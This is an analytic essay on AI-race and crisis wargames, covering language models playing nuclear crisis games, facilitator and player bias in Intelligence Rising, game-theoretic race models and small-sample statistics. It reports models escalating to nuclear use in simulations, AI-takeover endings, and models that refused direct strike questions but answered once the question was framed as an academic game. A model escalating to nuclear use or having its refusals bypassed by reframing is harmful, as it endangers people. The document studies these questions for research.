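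In the Stanford experiment, GPT-4 was more willing than the human teams to let the AI weapon pick targets, but in the George Mason game it was more cautious than the human committee. This could be because the experiment offered a list of options, while the George Mason game asked for open recommendations. The human committee might also have been unusually hawkish, which can't be judged from a single committee. Its members said in the debrief that they would probably have adopted some of GPT-4's ideas, such as plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, if an adviser had raised them. The model may therefore be more useful for advising a committee than for replacing one.

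### Snow Globe: doves, hawks and an automatic facilitator

Language models can run an entire game, including adjudication. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built a program called Snow Globe in which one model acts as facilitator and others as players. Each player gets the story so far and a short description of its character, and is asked what it does next. The facilitator is prompted to combine the plans into one account of what happens and to "include unexpected consequences". People can take over any of these roles. Hogan and Brennen note that, strictly speaking, a game without people is a simulated wargame rather than a true one.

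One Snow Globe experiment involved two imaginary countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both want a disputed province. Each leader was either a dove, told to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, told to pursue national goals even if that required war. Snow Globe ran each combination 20 times, with each move covering a year. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, in four with a dove leading Azuristan and a hawk leading Crimsonia, and in 14 with two hawks.

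Running this controlled comparison with human players would take weeks. The gap between one and four runs out of 20 could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 could not. Hogan and Brennen contrast this result with that of Lamparth and colleagues, whose models did not respond to the players' personalities. One possible explanation is that Snow Globe gave each leader a separate prompt with an explicit goal, whereas in the Stanford study one model wrote the lines of all six officials and had only their personalities to guide it.

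The hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war, so it is unsurprising that they fought more. The frequencies also depend on the facilitator model, which determines whether two belligerent plans end in a battle or a standoff. Hogan and Brennen themselves caution against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

The best-known games between language models are about nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

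On every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's move, announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, which range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models can't see. The side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game.

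Payne counts any action valued at 450 or more as nuclear use, with 450 being the value of a tactical strike on a military target. By that measure, at least one model used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count as 20 out of 21. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

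The 95 per cent figure is easy to misread, and people have described it in different ways. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, refers to threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, which is weaker than the paper's claim of use. The confusion comes partly from the paper's scale. Two of the options above 450 are threats, one to destroy cities (850) and one a final warning (950), so a model that skipped the tactical strike and made either threat would still score above 450. Payne notes that states made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The number of games with an actual explosion could therefore be somewhat lower than 20.

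Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose options at or above the tactical nuclear level in more than 11 per cent of its moves. An average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, 96 per cent of games would include at least one such choice. Both ways of counting are legitimate, and the count by game is more relevant to a real crisis, where the first nuclear strike is the one that matters.

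The post mainly criticizes the game's accidents. When a model chose any nuclear option, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace the choice with one up to three steps higher, never a lower one. There were 46 such accidents, and they caused two of the three strategic wars. Gemini chose the third deliberately. In one of the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into an attack on cities. Payne says clearly that these were accidents, but his table counts both wars under GPT-5.2.

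The scoring also favours escalation. A side that concedes while its opponent attacks loses ground, and neither side loses points for civilian deaths. Threats against cities count in full only after one side has crossed the nuclear threshold. The briefings favour escalation too, and one tells both leaders that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Human players given the same briefings and scoring might also have used nuclear weapons often, but Payne had no human teams play the game, so there is no human baseline for the 95 per cent figure. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

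### What a deadline does

GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, while 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond conventional force and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the 450 line every time and won six of eight games. On the last turn of one of these games, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

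The players in *Intelligence Rising* behaved similarly when they deployed risky systems on the final turn, leaving no one time to catch up. In both cases, a fixed end means the side that is behind has nothing to gain from restraint. The evidence from Payne's games is weaker than it looks, though, because the games with a deadline also had different stories from the open-ended ones. Those with a deadline were about a feared first strike, the survival of the government, a standoff or the last deposits of a mineral, while the open-ended ones were about alliances and the balance of power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He could do so by running each story with and without a deadline, which would be cheap with language models.

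Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people judge harmless, and that a deadline can overcome this restraint. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer an explanation for the escalation. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that learned from the published texts would have seen a lot of resolve and little of the doubt. Both explanations are plausible, but these games have not tested either.

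### Many runs of the same player

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to use games played only by models to learn about human crises. Such games provide data about language models, while analysts hold wargames to study human judgment. Payne is more hopeful. He thinks models could play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people, if researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like humans.

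More runs alone don't solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human leaders would use nuclear weapons in 20 per cent of crises of a certain kind and that a particular model would do so in 60 per cent. A thousand runs with the model would give an estimate between about 57 and 63 per cent. That estimate would be precise but wrong about people, because each run repeats the model's tendencies, whereas a thousand human teams would differ in experience, fear and ambition.

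The outcomes of Payne's games depended heavily on which models played. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening to destroy cities, in a game that ended after 16 turns. A researcher who had tested only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that the crisis was fairly stable.

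Using several models and rewording the prompts would help to reveal such habits. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) does this with nine models. Each model is shown the same nine rounds of a conflict over a fictional resource and chooses how aggressively to act in the tenth, with options ranging from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. Only the language of the prompt varies, so any consistent difference must come from the language. Several of the models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game, so refusing a direct question is weak evidence of how a model will play.

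These habits matter in themselves if governments come to rely on AI advisers, as they did in Kwa's second game. A researcher could give real models the role that a person like Adler usually plays and see how they advise a president under pressure. Snow Globe already lets people and models play together. The results would depend on the models available at the time, which are not the superintelligent systems in the scenario, but they would replace some of the guesswork about how an AI might behave.

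Language models could also help design games about the AI race. An organiser could have them play 500 runs in which theft of model weights succeeds on a roll of 5 or 6, and 500 in which it needs a 6. If nearly every run ended in war under both rules, she would have reason to suspect something else in the rules or the briefing was forcing the result, and could correct it before inviting human players. She would still need human teams to find out whether easier theft makes people more willing to sign a treaty.

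## How facilitators, players and rules shape the ending

Organisers can't run a human game 500 times under each version of a rule, so to judge whether the players' decisions produced an ending, a reader has to look at who ran the game, who played it and what the rules rewarded. *Intelligence Rising* is a good first case because its facilitators have published a lot about themselves and their players.

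### Three facilitators

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed the game, ran it, interpreted the results and, with Saeri, wrote the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who also designed the game push its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly, and they describe the three facilitators as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The facilitators' three doctorates are in history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems. In one afternoon, a facilitator might have to rule on a Chinese naval blockade, a lawsuit by Microsoft and a breakthrough in machine learning.

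According to the study, facilitators varied slightly in how they decided whether a government could nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American team has an even chance of passing each check when it tries to take over a company. Half of these attempts would succeed if the facilitator asked for one check, for opposition in Congress, but only a quarter would succeed if the facilitator also asked for a check on the company's legal challenge.

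Small differences in how safe the facilitator judges the systems to be matter even more. If two teams deploy AGI on the last turn and she gives each system an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both turn out safe in 64 per cent of games. If she gives each a 50 per cent chance, that falls to 25 per cent, even though the players have done the same things.

Facilitators can also add events. When several teams reached RTAI on the final turn, it was sometimes because the facilitator had closed the gap between the leader and the others by introducing a breakthrough as an independent discovery. The study doesn't report how often this happened, so it's unclear how much of the pattern is due to the players.

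The three facilitators also shared lessons between games and made small changes to the rules and materials. This probably made the games more consistent, but it makes the facilitators' agreement less informative. If one of them had told the other two after a few games that cyber theft usually works, all three might later have remembered many successful thefts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three sets of reflections are not independent.

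In RAND's Day After exercises, the facilitator can't change the scripted second crisis, but she leads the discussion as National Security Advisor. If she asks how the United States should respond to China before the group has decided who attacked, the players may start to assume it was China.

### Control teams in the 1960s

RAND researchers were already arguing about these problems in 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in drafts circulated through RAND's internal mail. Schelling defended the method, but Levine worried that biases in the games would spoil even the hypotheses they generated, and that readers would treat a game's result as evidence when it wasn't. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

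Jones also designed three games about imaginary European crises set in the late 1960s, which Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used to study the method. In the first game, a blue team played the United States and Norway and a red team played the Soviet Union. Each team had about an hour to agree on its plans, then explained them to everyone else. A control team decided what would have happened and played all the other countries, including the rest of NATO. On the second morning, it also designed new developments to force the players to sharpen their policies. The facilitator of a free-form AI game does much the same job as the control team, often alone.

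Averch and Lavin found that a game's structure sometimes determined how fast a crisis escalated and how much effect threats and diplomacy had. The structure could also make it harder for players to understand what their opponent wanted. They called limiting the control team's role "troublesome". The crisis moved to a different part of Europe each time the structure changed, so either change could explain a difference in escalation. Averch and Lavin concluded that crisis games predict poorly and that conclusions drawn from them alone are doubtful, but that the games can suggest theories for researchers to test in other ways.

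*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists variations in the form and content of RAND's political games that any thorough study of the method should test. Published accounts of AI-race games describe little testing of this kind. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* changed their game several times to improve it, but they did not set out to measure how each change affected the endings.

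### Who the players were

Five of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. These games had 20 to 60 participants each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of eight to twelve people. Of these, 19 were for university courses, other training courses and student groups, seven for think tanks and NGOs, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for other kinds of groups.

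Most of the participants knew a good deal about AI.

| Participants' background in AI development or governance | Games |
|---|---|
| More than half already worked in the field | At least 10 |
| More than half were training to join it | 15 |
| At least a couple worked in it or were training to join it | 14 |
| Fewer than that, or unknown | At most 4 |

At least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues think made the players' actions more realistic. That is probably true of decisions about research, but knowing how a company trains a model doesn't help a player predict what a president will do after losing a satellite. The organisers also found most of their groups by word of mouth, so many of the players came from the same social circles and had probably read the same arguments about AI risk.

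Players' professions influenced what they did. People with a technical background often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while people from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. This could plausibly affect the ending, since a group of engineers might put more effort into research and reach RTAI sooner, with fewer regulations in place, than a group of civil servants.

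In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both took part in simulations called the Cold War Games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists were restrained. The two divisions also disagreed strongly about how to study nuclear war, so the games may have differed as well as the players. Still, someone who watched only the mathematicians play would have come away with a very different idea of how a nuclear crisis ends than someone who watched only the social scientists.

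Recruitment biases some findings more than others. Safety advocates appeared in almost every *Intelligence Rising* game, but this is weak evidence about real governments because many of the players came from groups already worried about AI. Recruitment doesn't easily explain, however, why no team delayed deployment.

### Westerners playing Chinese leaders

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the players acting as China's government were steadier than the American team. When the China team won the race, it had often reduced AI risks as far as it could.

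There are several reasons to doubt that this is good evidence about China. None of the in-person games was held there. The organisers held 21 in Britain, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore, and ran another eight games entirely online. The study describes the participants as mostly younger, more educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America, and many of them were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The study also points out that players who are comfortable in a role may still portray it inaccurately.

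A player who has little idea what a Chinese leader would do, and who joined the game out of worry about AI, may well fall back on that worry and play the leader as cautious. The same player has probably watched American presidents on television for years and can easily imitate an impulsive one. China would then look more careful than the United States even if the two real governments were equally reckless. Averch and Lavin noted a similar problem in 1964, writing that players lacked the knowledge and experience of real officials, particularly those of other countries.

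The rules also make it easier to play China responsibly than the United States. The Chinese government faces no elections and can usually get Tencent to work on safety by asking. An American player would have to persuade Alphabet, and might lose the presidency two turns later.

The facilitators had grown more accepting of a Chinese victory after watching many games in which a winning China was careful. If that care came from the players' own caution, a real Chinese victory could be more dangerous than it looked in those games.

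Organisers could test this by asking the same people to play the same scenario twice, first as one government and then as the other. If they were cautious only when they played China, their image of China would be the likely reason. To learn whether that image was accurate, organisers would also want players who had worked in the Chinese government or studied it for years, preferably including Chinese citizens. Former officials might be reluctant to show their own government behaving badly, but they would know how it makes decisions.

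### Fast progress and four teams

By 2024, the designers of *Intelligence Rising* thought the game's deliberately fast AI progress had proved surprisingly accurate. But because they had built that speed into the game, its results can't be evidence that AI will advance quickly. They also can't show what would happen if AI stalled for a decade and governments had time to catch up.

The choice of teams also affects the results. One pattern in the study is that players form blocs along national lines. But two states and two companies can be paired in only three ways: each company with its own government, each company with the rival government, or both governments against both companies. Players may have had good reasons for choosing the national pairing, but a game with a French lab, a Gulf investor and an Indian government would have given them many more possible alliances.

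No team plays a start-up, so facilitators introduce start-ups as sudden outside events. The designers originally chose Microsoft largely because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and they assumed the partnership would last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now consider the focus on big companies a limitation, since small ones have produced many of the most innovative AI systems. They defend having few teams by arguing that a few companies and the states that govern them hold most of the power over advanced AI, so adding players might not change much.

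### When a race becomes a coordination problem

A mathematical model has no facilitator or human players, so it shows more clearly how much a rule can change the outcome. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models a race between two countries. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk.

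Exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI first and receive a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the greater danger of catastrophe.

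Abraham and colleagues don't estimate these values, so this example uses invented ones: *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. Each pair of payoffs lists the United States first and China second.

| United States | China | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30, 70 | 10, 50 |
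| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When the shared cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

When the cost is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 60 is better than 50. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, since 30 is better than 10. The game now has two stable outcomes, in which both countries hold back or both accelerate. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Neither government has a reason any longer to cheat on a rival that keeps its word, but each has to be confident that the other will keep it.

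Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That extra chance is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game if it is smaller. In this example, the switch comes when *c* is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the real race is already on the cooperative side of this line. The usual assumptions behind racing are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions also imply a greater danger of war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma and conclude that cooperation is the better strategy.

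Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks. If instead the United States believes the cost is 10 and China believes it is 30, the United States accelerates regardless of what China does, and China's best response is to accelerate too. In the second AI Futures Project game that Kwa described, a worried China likewise failed to stop the race. In the first game, a worried American government succeeded. The model can't reproduce that result because its two countries are equally strong and can't bargain.

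The result also depends on how much danger each country adds by racing. In the model, the full loss applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a second country can join the race without making things worse. If the loss were 30 when one country accelerated but 60 when both did, a country whose rival was already racing would get 0 by joining and 10 by holding back. Both countries would then choose the baseline pace, whatever they expected from each other. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that would change the game if altered.

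### Prizes for second place and late starts

The same formula helps explain how victory conditions affect a wargame. *Intelligence Rising* doesn't count a safe second place as a win, so the gap between *A* and *B* is as wide as possible. If a treaty guaranteed the loser independence and a share of the benefits, raising *B* from 20 to 70, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.25 × 30, or 7.5. A shared cost of only 10 would then be enough to make the race a coordination game.

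This is an argument for the autonomy guarantees that Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend, provided that both sides believe them. An organiser could easily test the effect of scoring by telling half of the groups that a country that comes second with its government and institutions intact has also won. If those groups signed and kept more treaties, the scoring probably caused some of the treaty failures in the original games.

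The starting date of a game has a similar effect. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it for as many rounds as it takes until somebody develops AGI. In each round, there is a probability *p* that AGI doesn't arrive. The countries meanwhile earn something from ordinary progress in AI. A country earns *C* per round if both hold back and *F* if it accelerates alone. Holding back is stable if

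((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the original numbers and a shared cost of 10, the second bracket is 10. If the chance of AGI is 50% in every round, the payoff from holding back must be at least 10 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating. If the chance is 10%, it must be only about 1.1 higher. Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI is less likely in each round, but only if holding back has at least a slightly higher payoff in the meantime.

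A designer who starts a game nine months before superintelligence has chosen a situation in which cooperation is difficult. *Intelligence Rising* begins about a decade before radically transformative AI (RTAI), so averaging the two games' endings would be misleading.

### Adding sabotage

Abraham and colleagues give each country only two options, neither of which is an attack. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND model whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

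Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs. Each makes competition and instability worse. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can help countries cooperate because they can punish a rival that breaks its word. When Root finally adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misaligned AI, conditions for cooperation can emerge. In both models, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

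Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace rather than lead to constant attacks. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate AI alone, and so would be discouraged from trying.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher replies that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If that's right, leaders would have little reason to be deterred, and Root's players would have an option that real governments lack.

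In a wargame, the facilitator has to settle this question whenever a player orders sabotage of a rival's data centres. If she thinks sabotage is easy, runners-up can stop the leader, but if she agrees with the RAND researcher, the leader will probably finish.

### The designers' defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about most of these weaknesses. Besides the facilitators' backgrounds, they disclose that facilitators earned a fixed fee for games with paying clients, that roughly half of the games were unpaid, and that facilitators often waived their fee for the rest. These disclosures let readers guess the direction of any bias in the results, but not its size.

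They also tried to keep the three facilitators from influencing one another during the study. Each facilitator listed answers alone before the three met, and Saeri gave each of them notes only on their own games. This was sensible because it kept the most confident person in the meeting from setting the agenda. But the facilitators had been discussing the game for years, so they may already have agreed with one another before the study began.

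The best argument that the facilitators didn't simply steer the games towards the results they expected is that players still surprised them. They hadn't expected one bloc to lead in AI research so often while the other led in cyber power, and the two Chinese teams acted as one without being told to. The designers also added a mechanism for computing power because a participant asked for it.

A surprising result can still come from the rules, since designers don't foresee every effect their rules will have. Cyber power is one of the scores a team can win on, so a bloc that is behind in research has an obvious reason to build it up. The split that surprised the facilitators could therefore result partly from their own victory conditions.

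### Remedies and their costs

More facilitators would help, especially people who didn't design the game. The *Intelligence Rising* team has been adding facilitators since 2023. To measure their effect, an organiser would have to randomly assign similar groups to them and keep the scenario the same. If four facilitators each ran six four-hour games with ten players, the study would require 24 games and 960 player-hours, or about two years at the pace of the original 43 games. The new facilitators would also have to learn the game without learning from the old ones how it usually ends, or they might reproduce those endings.

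A cheaper option is to have different people lead the session and adjudicate. Professional wargames sometimes do this with a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate. This requires extra staff, and the adjudicators still have their own opinions about China and computer security. But if two of them disagreed about a ruling, they would at least notice that it was open to dispute.

Blind coding would reduce bias in the interpretation. A notetaker writes down what happened in the game. Two people who don't know who ran it or what the organiser hopes to find then classify the ending, using a list that the organiser fixed beforehand. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose they classify 20 games as takeovers or not and agree on 16. If each of them calls half of the games takeovers, they would agree on about ten by chance. They agreed on six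 of the other ten, so kappa is 0.6. A low score would show that the categories were too vague.

In *Intelligence Rising*, facilitators did this work themselves. After a game, they filled in a form that asked them to recount the main events and rate how strongly eleven themes had been present, including espionage, military threats and agreements. Blind coders would need much fuller notes, which are hard to take when four teams are whispering or exchanging private messages online. Blind coding also can't remove the effect of a facilitator's ruling. If the facilitator decided that the AI was unsafe and this led to a takeover, the coders will correctly record a takeover.

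RAND researchers had built some of this into a game by the end of the Cold War. Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed the game in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* to test hypotheses about superpower crises, so it included a system for recording play and let them change key variables and run it again.

Organisers can also remove the facilitator's judgment entirely. Shubik and Brewer tried this in 1971 with a one-person computer game whose rules were less rigid than usual. More recently, Schneider designed a crisis game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems as an experiment, described in *International Crisis Stability War Game*. It had 580 players in 115 teams, drawn from government, the military, industry and universities. The teams made two separate moves, which nobody adjudicated. The sample is much larger than that of any AI-race game, but each team played only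 one side, so no opponent could respond to its decisions. A game like this can show what people would choose in a crisis, but it can't produce an ending such as a war or a treaty.

The most convincing test of whether facilitators' expectations shape the ending might be for rival teams to run the same scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own games about the future of AI and compare what they learn. Suppose one team expects races to end in deals and another expects war. They would agree on the opening situation, the victory conditions and the list of endings, then each run ten games with its own facilitators. If both teams saw mostly wars, the facilitators' expectations would be an unlikely explanation. If each team saw mostly the ending it expected, those expectations would be the first explanation to suspect. The teams would probably need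 months to agree on a scenario, since they would have to adopt the same assumptions on points where they disagree, such as how easy sabotage is.

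## What small samples and missing records allow one to conclude

Even with ten games per team, a large difference in results could be due to chance. Suppose one team saw war in seven of its ten games and the other in three. If war was equally likely in both sets of games, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 18 per cent of the time. Many AI-race exercises have had fewer than ten runs of any one scenario, and the study of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games does not include a count of how they ended.

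### Endings that never happen

Some outcomes never occur in any run. Let *p* be the chance that a single run ends a certain way. If the runs are independent, meaning that one run's ending says nothing about another's, the chance that *n* runs pass without that ending is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

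When an ending never occurs in 43 runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its true rate is about 7 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, 43 runs in a row without the ending would happen less than one time in twenty. For more than about ten runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

If all *n* runs end the same way, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on *p*, the probability of that ending. The chance of *n* identical endings is *p*ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is 0.05^(1/*n*).

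| Independent runs | Highest plausible rate if the ending never occurs | Lowest plausible rate if it always occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 43 | 7% | 93% |

All four groups that Smith and colleagues observed in Robot Insurgency said that the United States would have to cooperate with other countries, including China. If only half of all such groups held that view, four out of four would still express it about one time in sixteen. Both of the animal welfare games ended with escalation between the United States and China, which would happen about one time in twenty even if only 22 per cent of such games ended that way. A participant remarked that the endings matched, but only after seeing them. If a game had four equally likely endings, two runs would match a quarter of the time, and people would probably find the match striking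 whichever ending it was.

Mixed results from tiny samples are even less informative. The humans won one of the two AI Futures Project games that Kwa described, and the AIs won the other. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of AI takeover then runs from about 1 to 99 per cent.

The bound for 43 runs applies fairly well to one result from *Intelligence Rising*, that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators gave the deploying team this choice in almost every game, so the right number may be slightly lower than 43, but even with 40 games the bound would only rise from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent. The bound applies to how often teams would delay in further games with similar players and the same rules, not to how often a real company would.

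The Taiwan result is harder to use because the authors say only that China seized the island's chip plants in around a third of "the most recent games". The 95 per cent range is 7 to 70 per cent if that means three games out of nine, and 16 to 55 per cent if it means eight out of 24.

### Comparing two versions of a game

Comparing two versions of a wargame takes more runs than most people would guess. RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. If it had reversed the order of the two briefings for three of the groups, the clearest possible result would have been for those three all to favour an entente with China and the other three all to favour racing, or the reverse. Two of the 20 ways to choose which three groups get the reversed order would produce such a split, so it would arise by chance one time in ten even if the order had no effect.

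A more realistic effect would be much harder to detect. Suppose a policy halves the rate of AI takeover, from 50 to 25 per cent. An organiser would need about 58 runs with the policy and 58 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At the pace at which the 43 games were played, that would take about ten years.

RAND's large total doesn't solve this problem. The 52 runs that Girven counted covered nine scenarios, an average of about six each. A run about a pandemic provides no evidence about whether groups blame China for a cyberattack.

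### When 43 games count as twelve

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, but games led by the same facilitator tend to resemble one another, for instance because she always judges the safety of an advanced system in the same way. The correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 when two games led by the same facilitator are no more alike than two led by different facilitators, and 1 when all of a facilitator's games end the same way, so that a second game adds no information.

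If each facilitator leads *m* games, *N* games in total carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Dividing the 43 games evenly among three facilitators gives about 14.3 each. Let ρ be 0.2. This is an assumption, since the study contains no counts from which anyone could estimate the real figure. The divisor is then 1 + 13.3 × 0.2, or about 3.7, and the 43 games are worth about 12. The upper bound on an ending that never occurred rises from 7 to about 23 per cent.

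The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation.

| Assumed correlation within a facilitator's games | 43 games are worth about | Upper bound if the ending never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |

These figures are rough, because the facilitators shared some games and did not all lead the same number. The correlation also probably differs from one result to another. Takeovers may cluster strongly, because the facilitator decides how likely a system is to be safe. The correlation is probably smaller for decisions to delay, which the players make, although a facilitator who asks the question in a worried voice might get a different answer from one who asks it in passing.

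More games with the same facilitators would add little information. With a correlation of 0.2, three facilitators who ran a thousand games each would provide no more information than 15 independent games. If twelve facilitators had run the original 43 games, those games would have provided as much information as about 28 independent games, and the bound would have been 10 per cent.

The formula also doesn't account for what all 43 games had in common. They used largely the same rules and victory conditions, and many of the players came from the same circles. If the victory conditions encourage teams to deploy, they do so in every game, and playing more games under the same conditions wouldn't average out the effect.

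### Seventeen sets of notes

Facilitators' notes exist for 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, the study relies on memory, and some of those games had been played almost four years earlier.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the notes record an AI takeover in six of the 17 games, or 35 per cent. If none of the other 26 games ended that way, the overall rate is 6 out of 43, or 14 per cent. If all 26 did, it is 32 out of 43, or 74 per cent. Without evidence about those 26 games, any figure in between is possible.

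The games with notes may not be typical, because a facilitator may be keener to write up a game in which an AI exterminated humanity than one that ended with a discussion of chip subsidies. If facilitators wrote notes on 60 per cent of the takeovers and a third of the other games, the six recorded takeovers would imply ten in total, and the eleven other games with notes would imply 33. The true takeover rate would then be 10 out of 43, or 23 per cent, rather than the 35 per cent (6 of 17) among games with notes.

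The bias could also be in the opposite direction, with dramatic games less likely to have notes, because a chaotic final turn leaves the facilitator tired and short of time. The study doesn't explain why some games have notes and others don't, so there is no good way to correct for the bias.

Relying on memory creates a similar problem. The three facilitators, trying to recall what happened repeatedly over several years, will remember an invasion more easily than a quiet turn. Their separate lists couldn't correct for this, because all three could have forgotten the same uneventful games.

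### The Situation Room exercise of 2022

The US government has run its own exercise, but outsiders know almost nothing about the results. The first public account appears to be Billy Perrigo's August 2025 article in Time, *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, told Perrigo that in 2022 he had started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI.

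The meetings took place in the White House Situation Room. The departments of defence, state, energy and commerce sent representatives, as did the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, including by "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold".

That description suggests a wargame with two sides, more like *Intelligence Rising* than RAND's committees. It doesn't specify who played China, how many times they played, or whether one side's decisions changed the other's situation. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't tell Time how the exercises ended.

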